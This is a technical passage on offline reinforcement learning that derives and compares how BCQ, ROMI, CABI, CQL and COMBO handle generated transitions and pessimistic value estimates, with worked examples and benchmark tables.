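When BCQ trains on a mixture of real and generated transitions, the theorem no longer helps, because a generated transition may not exist in the real environment. A policy that stays inside the mixed batch has an exact value in the artificial environment built from that batch, but that environment includes the model's mistakes. Generated data can also distort transition probabilities that were correct. If the log has one transition from (s, a) to s₁, and the batch also has nine generated ones that end elsewhere, the probability of s₁ falls from 1 to 0.1. Forward rollouts also break coherence, since the last state of a rollout is usually not the start of any transition.

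The other problem concerns what counts as familiar. An autoencoder fitted to the mixture learns the mixture's actions. If β is the behaviour policy, ρ the rollout policy, and d(s) and d_model(s) are how often the log and the rollouts visit s, the action frequencies it learns are

β_mix(a | s) = [f · d(s) · β(a | s) + (1 − f) · d_model(s) · ρ(a | s)] / [f · d(s) + (1 − f) · d_model(s)]

Take the state above, where the log has 60 uses of A, 38 of B and 2 of C. Let the rollouts visit it 100 times as well, with 4 uses of A, 16 of B and 80 of C, and let both sources visit the state equally often as a fraction of their data. The real share f then decides which actions the discrete version allows:

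| Real share f | A | B | C | Allowed at τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 38% | 2% | A, B |
| 0.9 | 54.4% | 35.8% | 9.8% | A, B |
| 0.5 | 32% | 27% | 41% | A, B, C |
| 0.05 | 6.8% | 17.1% | 76.1% | C |

C passes the threshold once f falls below about 0.83. At f = 0.05, the constraint forbids both of the well-recorded actions and allows only C, which the log hardly contains. This happens without any change in the environment or any new measurements of C.

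The continuous version fails sooner because it draws ten candidate actions, and an overvalued action has to appear only once among them to be chosen. If the autoencoder reproduced these frequencies exactly, C would be among the ten 18% of the time at f = 1, 64% at f = 0.9 and over 99% at f = 0.5.

The effect depends on the rollout policy. If it is the policy being trained, as in MBPO, an error can reinforce itself. The critic overvalues C, so the policy picks C in its rollouts, the rollouts make C familiar, and BCQ then permits it. If the rollout policy imitates the log, ρ is close to β and the action frequencies hardly change, but the rollouts contribute few new actions. The autoencoder could instead be fitted to the real data only, but it would still have to extrapolate which actions are plausible in generated states that are absent from the log.

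Lyu, Li and Lu (2022), in *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It*, provide some evidence that this matters. Their method, CABI, adds filtered rollouts to the log before BCQ runs, and its rollout actions come from autoencoders fitted to the log. When they used random actions instead, BCQ did worse on four datasets for a simulated robotic hand than it did with no generated data. On a pen-twirling task with expert data, plain BCQ scored 114.9, CABI 127.6 and the random-action version 106.3. Random actions also lead to states where the dynamics model is less accurate, so the loosened constraint may not be the only cause.

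TD3+BC has a similar weakness, because its cloning term pulls the policy towards generated actions as strongly as towards real ones. If the real action is 0.2 and the generated one is 0.8, the cloning penalty for an even mixture is lowest at 0.5.

### Rollouts that run backwards: ROMI

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination*, proposed generating data for BCQ in the opposite direction. Their method, ROMI, starts from a real state and predicts how the agent could have got there:

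1. Fit a reverse model to the log, which takes a next state s′ and an action a and predicts the previous state s and the reward. It is an ensemble of Gaussian networks, like the forward models described earlier.
2. Fit a conditional autoencoder that proposes actions likely to have led to s′.
3. Pick a real state, propose an action, predict the state before it, and repeat from there for up to h steps.
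4. Add the transitions to the log, facing forwards in time, and run BCQ or CQL on the mixture.

Every generated trajectory therefore ends in a real state. ROMI generates all its data before policy training starts, so the policy cannot steer the rollouts toward states and actions where the critic is wrong. In the paper, η is the share of generated data, so f = 1 − η. The authors tried five values and kept the best for each domain. This was f = 0.9 everywhere except in the maze2d tasks, where it was 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the small, medium and large mazes.

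In maze2d, a point has to reach a goal and stay there. In antmaze, a four-legged robot has to walk to the goal. To isolate the effect of direction, Wang and colleagues also ran the same method with forward rollouts. The table shows mean normalised scores and standard deviations over three seeds:

| Task | Backward (ROMI-BCQ) | Forward | Plain BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze, sparse reward | 139.5 ± 3.6 | 8.1 ± 15.5 | 41.1 ± 7.6 |
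| maze2d-medium, sparse | 82.4 ± 15.2 | 93.6 ± 41.3 | 9.7 ± 14.2 |
| maze2d-large, sparse | 83.1 ± 22.1 | −2.5 ± 0.0 | 38.3 ± 10.4 |
| maze2d-umaze, dense reward | 98.3 ± 2.5 | 30.7 ± 0.9 | 37.0 ± 5.3 |
| maze2d-medium, dense | 102.6 ± 32.4 | 64.7 ± 37.0 | 37.9 ± 4.5 |
| maze2d-large, dense | 124.0 ± 1.3 | −0.7 ± 7.1 | 79.8 ± 12.2 |
| antmaze-umaze, fixed | 68.7 ± 2.7 | 79.5 ± 2.5 | 75.3 ± 13.7 |
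| antmaze-medium, play | 35.3 ± 1.3 | 26.2 ± 5.5 | 0.0 |
| antmaze-large, play | 20.2 ± 14.8 | 12.0 ± 3.3 | 0.0 |
| antmaze-umaze, diverse | 61.2 ± 3.3 | 66.8 ± 3.5 | 49.3 ± 9.9 |
| antmaze-medium, diverse | 27.3 ± 3.9 | 12.3 ± 2.1 | 0.0 |
| antmaze-large, diverse | 41.2 ± 4.2 | 17.8 ± 2.1 | 0.0 |

Backward rollouts raise BCQ's average score over the twelve tasks from 30.7 to 73.7, while forward rollouts raise it only to 34.0. Forward rollouts improve scores on the four antmaze tasks where plain BCQ scores zero, but lower them on four of the six maze2d tasks.

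The results come from only three seeds, and some of the spreads are very wide. Forward rollouts won on sparse maze2d-medium and both versions of antmaze-umaze. Their 11-point lead on sparse maze2d-medium has a standard error of about 25, so it could easily be chance. The 131-point gap on sparse maze2d-umaze is far too large to be chance. The baseline on that task is less certain than its spread suggests, because another table in the same paper reports 49.1 for plain BCQ instead of 41.1, but the ranking is the same with either score.

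In the sparse umaze task, a planner collected the log by moving between random points, so the log contains no examples of the agent standing still. Without generated data, BCQ reaches the goal and then oscillates in and out of the rewarded area, while ROMI-BCQ, which adds generated data, stays close to the goal.

With CQL on the walking robots, rollout direction mattered less often. ROMI did at least as well as the forward version on all 12 datasets, but the difference was under four points on seven of them. The difference was clearest on the hopper's medium data, where ROMI scored 72.3 ± 17.5 and the forward version 1.9 ± 0.1. Plain CQL scored 66.6 on the same data, so direction there mainly determined whether the generated data did harm.

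### Why direction matters near unseen walls

The logs in these mazes contain no collisions, so a dynamics model fitted to them has no information about walls. A forward rollout can start at a real state, pass through a wall and end in a state the logs don't cover. If the critic overvalues that state, bootstrapping carries the high value back to the real state, and the policy then steers the agent into the wall.

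Wang and colleagues work through this with a real state s_in, from which the log has a route to the goal, and an imagined state s₅. A forward rollout leads from s_in to s₅, and a backward one leads from s₅ to s_in:

- If s₅ is outside the log and the critic overvalues it, the forward rollout lures the policy away from a route that works. The backward rollout gives the policy no way to get from s_in to s₅, so it does no harm.
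- If s₅ is outside the log and the critic doesn't overvalue it, the forward rollout changes little. The backward rollout is useful, because it connects s₅ to a known route.
- If s₅ is in the log, either direction can help to join recorded routes.

The same asymmetry means that backward rollouts interfere less with BCQ's constraint than forward rollouts do. The first action of a forward rollout is generated at a real state, so it changes the action counts there. In a backward rollout, the actions are generated at generated states, so they change the counts at real states only where the generated and real states are close together. Backward rollouts also keep the batch coherent, provided the real state they end in starts a transition in the log. The generated state furthest from the data then starts a transition, so the critic trains on it. This avoids the missing updates that Sims and colleagues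 found at the ends of forward rollouts.

The backward transitions can still be false, because the reverse model has no information about walls either. It can trace a path back from the goal, through a wall, to a spot beside a recorded state on the other side. The learner then has a false shortcut that ends in real data. Wang and colleagues assume that the main source of error is predicting states outside the log, and that assumption does not cover this case. Short rollouts make such shortcuts less likely. In antmaze, where the reverse model is less accurate than in maze2d, lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 10 lowered the score on the large play task from 37.5 to 0. In maze2d, scores held up fairly well even at 20 steps.

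Accuracy does not explain ROMI's advantage, because backward prediction is no easier than forward prediction. On the random halfcheetah data, the reverse model's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 0.13 for the forward model. In antmaze, the reverse model was less accurate on five of the six datasets, yet backward rollouts performed better on four of those five. Forward rollouts performed better on the sixth, where the reverse model was more accurate.

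ROMI's choice of rollout actions fits less well with the argument about familiar actions. In maze2d, ROMI used uniformly random actions, with f as low as 0.3. This should leave BCQ with almost no constraint, yet ROMI got its best results there, probably because the model is very accurate in maze2d and the values of the newly permitted actions are therefore roughly right. Loosening the constraint is harmful only when the labels on the new actions are poor.

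### Later checks on backward rollouts

Lyu and colleagues tested forward and reverse models in a small two-dimensional world with a danger zone in the middle, where episodes end. The log came from a random policy and contained no transitions starting in the danger zone. Both models generated many states inside the zone, and the reverse model also generated many outside the world.

Their remedy, CABI, uses each model to check the other. After a forward step from s to ŝ′, the reverse model predicts a previous state from ŝ′, and CABI measures how far that is from s. It checks backward steps in the same way and keeps the 20% of transitions with the smallest discrepancy. They ran it with BCQ on 12 robotic-hand datasets, using five seeds:

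| Data added to the log | Total score over 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| None (plain BCQ) | 476.7 |
| Forward rollouts | 520.6 |
| Backward rollouts | 526.5 |
| Both, unfiltered | 529.2 |
| Both, filtered (CABI) | 607.0 |

Direction made little difference on these tasks, where the forward and backward versions differ by 6 points in total, or half a point per dataset. The tasks have no maze walls to pass through, which fits the explanation for ROMI's results, though the two papers differ in other ways. Half of CABI's total gain comes from one dataset, expert demonstrations of moving a ball, where the score rose from 41.6 to 105.9. On human demonstrations of pen twirling, all three unfiltered versions did worse than plain BCQ. Across these tasks, filtering therefore helped BCQ more than the choice of direction did.

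With TD3+BC on 15 walking-robot datasets, CABI raised the total score from 979.3 to 1,020.7, an average gain of less than three points per dataset. Lyu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the cloning term. *Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation* (2024) also uses backward rollouts, generating paths from states the expert never visited to states the expert visited.

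### Choosing which actions to make familiar

If generated actions help define which actions the policy may take, it makes sense to generate good ones. Two methods from late 2026 do this by choosing the best of several candidate actions, as BCQ does, but when generating the data instead of in the policy.

*FaST* (Campa, Das and Das, 2026) generates single transitions instead of rollouts. Separate models produce the state, the action, the next state, the reward and a flag for whether the episode ends. For each generated state, the method can draw ten actions from a model of the behaviour policy and keep the one with the highest advantage (the estimated value of the action minus that of the state). TD3+BC or implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values without querying actions outside its training data, then trains a policy on the generated data alone (f = 0).

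On medium and medium-replay data for the three walking robots, training with the selected actions beat training on the real data in 11 of 12 comparisons, with an average gain of 8.9 points across all 12. On the hopper's medium-replay data, TD3+BC scored 62.4 with real data, 52.9 with ordinary generated data and 90.8 with the selected actions. A cloning term that pulls the policy towards better actions evidently helps.

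The method fails when the advantage estimates are wrong. On the halfcheetah medium-expert data, TD3+BC's score fell from 88.6 with real data to 65.8, and IQL's fell from 93.1 to 71.2. Discarding generated transitions with low advantages gave similar scores, so Campa and colleagues attribute the drop to the estimates rather than the selection method. They suspect that a value function fitted to data from two policies can rank the weaker policy's actions higher in states that both visited. The walker2d medium-expert data showed no such failure, so mixing data from two policies doesn't alone explain it.

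de Freitas, Ziakas and Russo (2026), in *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models*, start from an agent built much like BCQ. A generative model fitted to the log proposes four actions, and a critic picks one. To generate data, they draw 32 proposals, shift each a short distance in the direction that the critic's gradient favours, and keep the best according to a two-step rollout. The proposal model then trains on a growing mixture, which is 71.4% generated by the end, while the critic stays as it was after training on real data.

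On three robot-arm tasks with camera images, the original agent succeeded 48.2% of the time on average. Adding generated transitions with unselected actions lowered this to 42.2%, even though the actions came from the agent's own proposal model. Adding generated transitions with the selected and shifted actions raised it to 51.6%. These are averages over three seeds, and most of the gain came from one task, moving a single cube.

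On the cube task, selecting and shifting actions without rollouts gave a success rate of 89.3%, compared with 90.9% for the full method, a difference well within the noise. The critic's choice of actions accounts for most of the improvement, and there is no clear evidence that the dynamics model helped. When the critic also trained on the generated transitions, the success rate fell to 30.7%, with a standard deviation of 25.5. De Freitas and colleagues caution that this run also changed other things, including the rewards and the conditions of the policy updates.

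## Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions: CQL

CQL adds a penalty to the critic's loss that lowers the estimated value of actions the log rarely contains, and it does not restrict which actions the policy can select. BCQ instead leaves the Q-function's overestimates in place and stops the policy from acting on them. Both methods were designed for real data alone.

### From the critic loss to the CQL objective

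The ordinary critic loss is ½ · E_D[(Q(s, a) − y)²], where y is the Bellman target r + γQ_old(s′, a′) and E_D averages over the log. Kumar and colleagues first add the term

α · E_μ[Q(s, a)]

where E_μ averages over recorded states with actions drawn from a chosen distribution μ(a | s), and α sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the loss now pushes down the value of every action that μ picks, including recorded ones. A second term pushes recorded actions back up, which gives the full objective:

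α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_D[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

With a table in place of a network, each entry has its own minimum. Let π_β(a | s) be the frequency of action a among the recorded actions in s. The part of the loss that involves Q(s, a) is then proportional to

α · (μ − π_β) · Q + ½ · π_β · (Q − y)²

and setting its derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = y − α · (μ(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1)

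Actions that are more frequent under μ than in the log lose value, and those that are less frequent gain. Suppose the log has two actions in some state, with frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, and μ is the new policy, which takes each half the time. With α = 1, the common action gains 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.44 and the rare one loses 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4. The policy's expected value falls by 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.44 = 1.78. Without the second term, the two actions would lose 0.56 and 5, and the expected value would fall by 2.78.

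The average over the recorded frequencies doesn't move at all (0.9 × 0.44 − 0.1 × 4 = 0), so the penalty widens the gap between recorded behaviour and the new policy. In general, when μ is the new policy π, its expected value falls by α times

χ²(s) = Σₐ (π(a | s) − π_β(a | s))² / π_β(a | s)

This quantity, the chi-squared divergence, is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

The second term has to use the recorded frequencies. Kumar and colleagues prove that with any other choice, the penalty can raise the estimated value of some policy. In the example, if the second term pushed up both actions equally, the estimated value of a policy with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 would rise by 0.44.

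### The version used in practice

The policy changes throughout training, so μ has to change too. The practical version picks the μ that maximises E_μ[Q] plus the entropy of μ, a measure of how spread out it is. The solution makes μ(a | s) proportional to exp Q(s, a), and the objective becomes

α · E_D[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a)] + ½ · E_D[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. For two actions with values 10 and 12, it equals 12.13, and its gradient puts 88% of the downward push on the second action. The penalty therefore mostly lowers the value of whichever action currently has the highest Q-value, where an overestimate does the most damage.

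The other half of the penalty uses the recorded actions directly, so CQL doesn't need BCQ's autoencoder or any other model of the behaviour policy. Kumar and colleagues say CQL adds about 20 lines of code to SAC. The sum can't be computed exactly when actions are continuous, so the code estimates it from ten uniformly random actions and ten from the current policy, weighting each to account for how likely it was to be drawn.

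That estimate gets noisy when actions have many dimensions. The CQL(ρ) variant makes μ proportional to the previous policy times exp(Q), and it trained more steadily on a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. It scored 55.8 on pen twirling with human demonstrations, against 37.5 for the log-sum-exp version, but the log-sum-exp version did better on three walking-robot datasets.

### What the theorems guarantee

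Both main theorems concern a fixed policy π and a table of values. Write S[x] for the expected discounted sum of a quantity x along a trajectory that follows π. Theorem 3.1 covers the objective with only the downward term. With high probability, at every recorded state and every action,

Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q^π(s, a) − α · S[μ/π_β] + S[C·R_max / ((1 − γ)√n)]

where Q̂ is the learned value, R_max the largest reward, n the number of recordings of a pair, and C a constant that depends on the noise in the environment. The last term allows for sampling error. If α is large enough to outweigh it, the learned value is too low for every action. This is a pointwise bound.

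Theorem 3.2 covers the full objective with μ = π, and bounds only the policy's expected value:

V̂^π(s) ≤ V^π(s) − α · S[χ²] + S[C·R_max / ((1 − γ)√n)]

Here n is the number of times the state was recorded. Giving up the pointwise guarantee makes the estimate tighter, but the values of individual actions may now be too high, as with the common action in the example, whose value rose by 0.44. The average over the policy's own choices is still too low, and the Bellman target uses that average.

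The conditions matter:

- **Support.** Theorem 3.1 requires μ to pick only recorded actions, and the proofs assume for simplicity that every action has a positive frequency in every recorded state. Yet the actions that cause most trouble offline have a frequency of zero. In a table, nothing would stop the penalty from driving their values to minus infinity. In a network, shared weights and a finite number of updates limit the fall.
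- **Sampling error.** If the log gave exact averages, any α above zero would do. Otherwise the required α shrinks as recordings accumulate. It also grows without limit as π approaches the behaviour policy, because χ² goes to zero and leaves nothing to cancel the error.
- **A slowly changing policy.** A further theorem extends the bound to training, provided the policy stays close to the one implied by the current Q-values. For this reason Kumar and colleagues gave the policy a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the critic's.
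- **The function approximator.** They extend the result to linear functions and, under restrictive assumptions, to very wide networks. They leave ordinary deep networks open.

A valid lower bound can also be too low to be useful. If every state looked like the example, the shortfall would add up to 1.78/(1 − γ), or 178 at γ = 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, returns at that γ lie between 0 and 100, so the bound would be lower than any possible return.

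### One decision, two methods

Kumar and colleagues also show that the final policy maximises its return in the artificial environment built from the log, minus a penalty of α/(1 − γ) times the average χ² over the states it visits. BCQ's theory uses the same kind of environment, but with a hard limit on actions instead of a penalty.

Take again the state in which the log has 60 uses of action A, 38 of B and 2 of C. Suppose the episode ends after this choice, and the estimated rewards are 40, 38 and 60. Discrete BCQ with τ = 0.3 rules out C, whatever its estimate, and takes A. CQL maximises the expected reward minus α · χ², which gives these policies:

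| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Discrete BCQ | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CQL, α = 1 | 70.8% | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| CQL, α = 10 | 61.1% | 34.9% | 4.0% |

If C really is worth 60, CQL with α = 1 earns 44.3 on average and BCQ earns 40. If the two recordings were lucky and C is worth 10, CQL earns 33.2 and BCQ still earns 40. Which method is better depends on how far one can trust a high estimate from two recordings. (The training loop only approximates this optimum.)

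A second difference appears only with neural networks. A policy constraint keeps unfamiliar actions out of the targets but does not constrain the values the network assigns to them. Kumar and colleagues compared the highest Q-value among random actions with the Q-value of the recorded action on expert hopper data. For BEAR, a method that keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy, the random actions had the higher value, the gap grew throughout training, and the policy eventually deteriorated. For CQL, the recorded action generally had the higher value. They did not run this test on BCQ.

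### Over- and underestimation in the original experiments

The 2020 paper also tested the bound directly by comparing predicted values with the learned policies' actual discounted returns. The table shows the predicted value minus the actual return for three hopper datasets. The ensembles use the lowest estimate among several critics.

| Hopper data | CQL | Downward term only | Ensemble of 2 | Ensemble of 20 | BEAR |
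|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium-expert | −43.2 | −151.4 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 65.9 |
| medium-replay | −10.9 | −22.9 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399.5 |
| medium | −7.5 | −156.7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4.3 |

An expert hopper earns about 3.2 per step, or roughly 320 in total after discounting at γ = 0.99, so CQL's underestimates are moderate. Dropping the upward term makes them much larger, and on the medium data doing so reduced the undiscounted return from 1,866 to 1,028. But the test is narrow, covering only three datasets from one robot, and BEAR's error was small on one of them.

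CQL's scores, averaged over four seeds, made it the standard baseline. It roughly matched the best earlier methods on data from a single policy and did far better on some mixtures. On hopper data that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 110.5, compared with 11.1 for the next best method. In the medium antmaze with "play" data, it scored 61.2 while every other method scored zero. On Atari's Q*bert, with 1% of a learning agent's experience, it scored 14,012 points, compared with 384 for the better of two other methods.

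Some of those comparisons are weaker than they look. The comparisons on the D4RL tasks did not include BCQ. The competing methods' scores for walker2d are identical on the medium-expert and medium-replay data, which suggests a copying mistake. On pen-twirling data that included recordings of a cloned policy, behavioural cloning outscored CQL, 56.9 to about 40.

### CQL in the comparisons of 2025 and 2026

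CQL no longer leads. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with eight other methods, including their own, CPQL. These are total normalised scores for some of them:

| Tasks | Cloning | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL | EPQ | CPQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, 15 datasets | 744.1 | 1,013.2 | 1,010.2 | 1,033.1 | 1,193.7 | 1,252.1 |
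| Robotic hand, 8 datasets | 93.9 | 115.7 | 93.6 | 118.1 | 128.7 | 166.7 |
| Antmaze, 6 datasets | 120.0 | 163.8 | 303.6 | 378.0 | 326.2 | 397.6 |

CQL scores about the same as TD3+BC, a much simpler method, on the walking robots, but much higher in the mazes, which require stitching. Only the walking-robot scores are new evidence about CQL, since the other two rows repeat its 2020 results. The new scores also differ a lot from the old ones. CQL now gets 88.7 instead of 48.6 on the hopper's medium-replay data, and 108.5 instead of 153.9 on walker2d's expert data. Changes in the datasets and code probably explain much of this, so differences between CQL scores from different papers mean little.

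The two stronger methods on the right, EPQ and CPQL, are less pessimistic versions of CQL. EPQ penalises only states where the log covers the actions poorly. CPQL keeps the CQL penalty but computes its targets over several recorded steps, so the learned values describe a mixture of the behaviour policy (with weight λ) and the new policy. The penalty averages to zero over the recorded actions, so it lowers the mixture's value by only 1 − λ times as much as it lowers the new policy's value. With λ = 0.5, the fall of 1.78 in the example becomes 0.89.

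In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), who were not promoting a CQL variant, re-implemented a range of methods and simulated tuning each one with a limited number of test episodes. IQL and ReBRAC, a descendant of TD3+BC, performed best across nine datasets. When they merged the components of existing methods into one configurable algorithm, they left out CQL because its "substandard performance does not justify its complexity". CQL was also slower, taking 9.8 minutes for a million updates in their code, compared with 3.1 for TD3+BC and 4.0 for IQL.

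### Choosing α

As the A, B and C example suggests, a poorly chosen α can turn CQL into unrestrained Q-learning or near-imitation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 to 10 as the usual range for a fixed α. Kim and Oh varied α on walker2d data and found that CQL's scores were much more sensitive to it than CPQL's.

Kumar and colleagues tried adjusting α automatically. Their adaptive version sets a threshold τ for the gap between the log-sum-exp and the average Q-value of the recorded actions. α rises while the gap exceeds τ and falls towards zero while the gap is smaller. This helped greatly in the mazes, where it succeeded 53% of the time on one medium dataset, compared with 21% for a fixed α of 5. But τ also needs tuning. At τ = 2, α sometimes reached the millions and the Q-values fell to around minus one million. At τ = 10, Q-values on some human demonstrations diverged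 above one million. Kumar and colleagues settled on 5 for those tasks and 10 for the walking robots. They could choose τ without testing policies in the environment because these failures are visible in the Q-values on the log.

Larger logs need less pessimism, in both theory and practice. For Atari, Kumar and colleagues used α = 4 with 1% of the data and α = 1 with 10%. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) bounds how far a version of CQL that also regularises the policy falls short of the best policy. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n transitions if the weight on the Bellman error, relative to the pessimistic term, grows in proportion to √n. It requires the log to cover the best policy well, but not every policy.

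*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) found a similar trade-off outside D4RL. CQL's predicted values came closest to the logged returns, while those of BCQ and a Q-learning baseline varied less across settings. The study measured accuracy against recorded episodes and used the most accurate step from each run, so its results don't show which policy would perform best.

### Thin and uneven data

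The penalty depends on an action's share of the recordings in a state, not on the number of recordings. In the first example, the rare action loses 4 when the log has 9 recordings of the common action and 1 of the rare one. It still loses 4 with 900 and 100, although 100 recordings may be enough to estimate its value. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides by the count, lowering the target by α(μ − π_β)/n, so the penalty shrinks as the number of recordings grows. The standard version does not divide by the count, and Kim and Oh describe it as penalising rarely observed states too heavily.

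Uneven coverage can also make CQL treat equivalent states differently. Take two mirror-image states in which the first action is worth 10 and the second 12. In the log, the first action outnumbers the second 9 to 1 in one state, and the ratio is reversed in the other. With the same even policy and α = 1, CQL estimates the two actions' values as 10.44 and 8 in the first state, and 6 and 12.44 in the second. It ranks the worse action higher only in the first state.

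*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) argues that this unevenness harms generalisation more than pessimism itself does. For infinitely wide networks trained to reproduce given pessimistic values, the paper proves that arbitrarily strong pessimism need not hurt performance in new situations if it respects the task's symmetries, while milder pessimism that breaks them can. The authors also trained a simulated arm at four positions a quarter-turn apart and tested it at others. Performance stayed close to optimal under symmetric pessimism ten times larger than the highest return, but worsened as asymmetric pessimism grew. The proof assumes that the policy is already optimal in the training situations, which an offline learner often can't achieve.

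### States outside the log

CQL applies its penalty only at recorded states, which are the only states whose values enter Bellman targets on real data. If the trained policy reaches other states, it relies on the network to generalize the pessimism to them.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* that CQL's pessimism carries over to states near the logged ones. They trained a policy with CQL and then continued training it online with SAC, starting either from CQL's Q-function or from one fitted to the same policy without a penalty. On the halfcheetah's medium-expert data, the run without pessimism lost the initial policy, and its average return fell to zero at one point. Starting from CQL's Q-function prevented this. With random data, which covers the actions well, the choice made little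 difference. Lee and colleagues attribute the protection to the fact that the first online states differ only slightly from the logged ones. A rollout from a dynamics model can go much further from the log, to states where CQL has never lowered any value, so COMBO applies the penalty to the generated states themselves.

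## CQL on real and generated data together: COMBO

COMBO (conservative offline model-based policy optimisation) extends CQL's penalty to states that appear only in model rollouts. Yu and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for training in which every batch contains both real and generated transitions.

### The algorithm

COMBO follows the offline version of MBPO and changes how the critic learns:

1. Train seven dynamics models on the log and keep the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions.
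2. Generate short rollouts from logged states, using either the current policy or random actions, and add them to D_model.
3. Update the critic on a batch with real share f, using the loss below.
4. Update the actor to maximise the critic's values, then return to step 2.

The critic minimises

β · (E_ρ[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_{d_f}[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

The first part lowers values on state-action pairs drawn from ρ and raises them on recorded pairs, weighted by β, which corresponds to CQL's α. Here ρ is the distribution of state-action pairs that the current policy visits inside the model, so the first part lowers values at new states as well as for new actions. The second part is the ordinary Bellman error, averaged over the mixture d_f = f·d + (1 − f)·d_model.

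### What the penalty does to one pair

With a table of values, the part of the loss that involves a single entry is

β · (ρ − d) · Q + ½ · d_f · (Q − y)²

where ρ, d and d_f are the densities of that pair, and y is its average target. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = y − β · (ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)) / d_f(s, a)

Suppose the rollouts in the training batch also supply the pairs for the penalty, so that d_model = ρ. A pair that appears only in rollouts has d = 0, and its value falls by βρ/((1 − f)ρ) = β/(1 − f). A pair that appears only in the log has ρ = 0, and its value rises by βd/(fd) = β/f. A pair that is equally common in both keeps its value. For β = 1:

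| Real share f | Pair only in rollouts | Pair only in the log | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.05 | +20 | 21.05 |
| 0.5 | −2 | +2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | −10 | +1.11 | 11.11 |

Unlike CQL's penalty in a table, the penalty on an unlogged pair is finite, because the rollout supplies a target to balance it.

Even with β fixed, the size of the adjustment depends heavily on f. When the batch has few real transitions, the generated pairs get almost the smallest penalty possible, while logged pairs that the rollouts miss get a large bonus. Most of these logged pairs contain actions that the current policy avoids, so the bonus pulls the policy back towards the log. Once the policy takes such an action, the rollouts contain it and the bonus shrinks.

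Each of these changes applies to a single backup, and bootstrapping adds them up along a trajectory. On the hopper's medium data, COMBO used β = 5 and f = 0.5, which by this formula would subtract 10 for every step outside the logged data. That is about three times the reward an expert hopper gets per step, so the penalty would strongly discourage a policy from staying there.

In the earlier example of mixture shift, a pair had density 0.01 in the log and 0.09 in the rollouts, with a real target of 10 and a generated target of 14. At f = 0.5 the fitted value was 13.6. COMBO with β = 1 subtracts 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, which leaves 12. At f = 0.05 the value falls only from 13.98 to 13.05, and at f = 0.9 it falls from 12 to 7.6. If the true value is 10, the estimates at f = 0.5 and f = 0.05 are still too high, and the estimate at f = 0.9 is too low. The adjustment depends only on how often the pair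 appears in each source, so it would be the same if the model's target of 14 were correct.

### Adding real states to the penalty

Yu and colleagues found that training improved more steadily when they added real states to ρ, so in practice they drew the states for the penalty from the mixture d_f for every task except the D4RL hopper. As in CQL, the actions come from a distribution ψ(a | s) that favours high Q-values.

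This changes the arithmetic. At a state that appears only in rollouts, d_f(s) occurs in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, and the value of an action falls by

β · ψ(a | s) / μ(a | s)

where μ is the rollout policy. If ψ and μ agree, the fall is β at any f, instead of β/(1 − f). At a state that appears only in the log, the value falls by β(ψ/π_β − 1/f), with π_β the recorded action frequencies. This is CQL's penalty with 1/f in place of 1, so recorded actions get a larger bonus than in CQL.

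No single choice worked for every robot. On the medium data, Yu and colleagues report these scores when they changed one setting and kept the others:

| Setting | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty at rollout states only | 97.2 | 1.8 |
| Penalty at real and rollout states | 56.0 | 81.9 |
| Random actions in rollouts | 97.2 | 7.9 |
| Current policy's actions in rollouts | 52.6 | 81.9 |

The wrong choice nearly halves the score on hopper and makes the policy fail on walker2d. COMBO picks these settings, along with β and f, by a rule that uses only the logged data, but the score differences between settings are much larger than most of the gaps between competing algorithms.

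### The lower bound

As with CQL, the main theorem states that a large enough β makes the learned values too low. Write S[x] again for the expected discounted sum of x along a trajectory that follows π. With high probability,

Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q^π(s, a) − β · S[(ρ − d)/d_f] + f · S[ε_s] + (1 − f) · S[ε_m]

Here ε_s is the sampling error of a backup on real data, which shrinks as recordings accumulate. ε_m is the model's error in one backup:

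ε_m = |r − r̂| + 2γ·R_max·δ/(1 − γ)

where δ is the share of next-state probability that the model misplaces.

The penalty term can be negative for some pairs, since the log's bonus counts against it. Yu and colleagues therefore prove their lower bound only for the policy's expected value averaged over starting states. Pairs then count in proportion to how often the policy visits them in the model, which is ρ. The average penalty is β times

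ν(ρ, f) = E_ρ[(ρ − d)/d_f]

They show that ν is never negative and that it grows with f.

In the two-action example from CQL, the actions have frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 in the logged data, and the new policy takes each half the time. With only real data (f = 1), the average penalty ν is 1.78, the same fall in expected value as in CQL. It drops to 1.20 at f = 0.9, 0.38 at f = 0.5 and 0.03 at f = 0.05. The average penalty is therefore weak when a large share of the data is generated, which is also when the critic depends most on the model.

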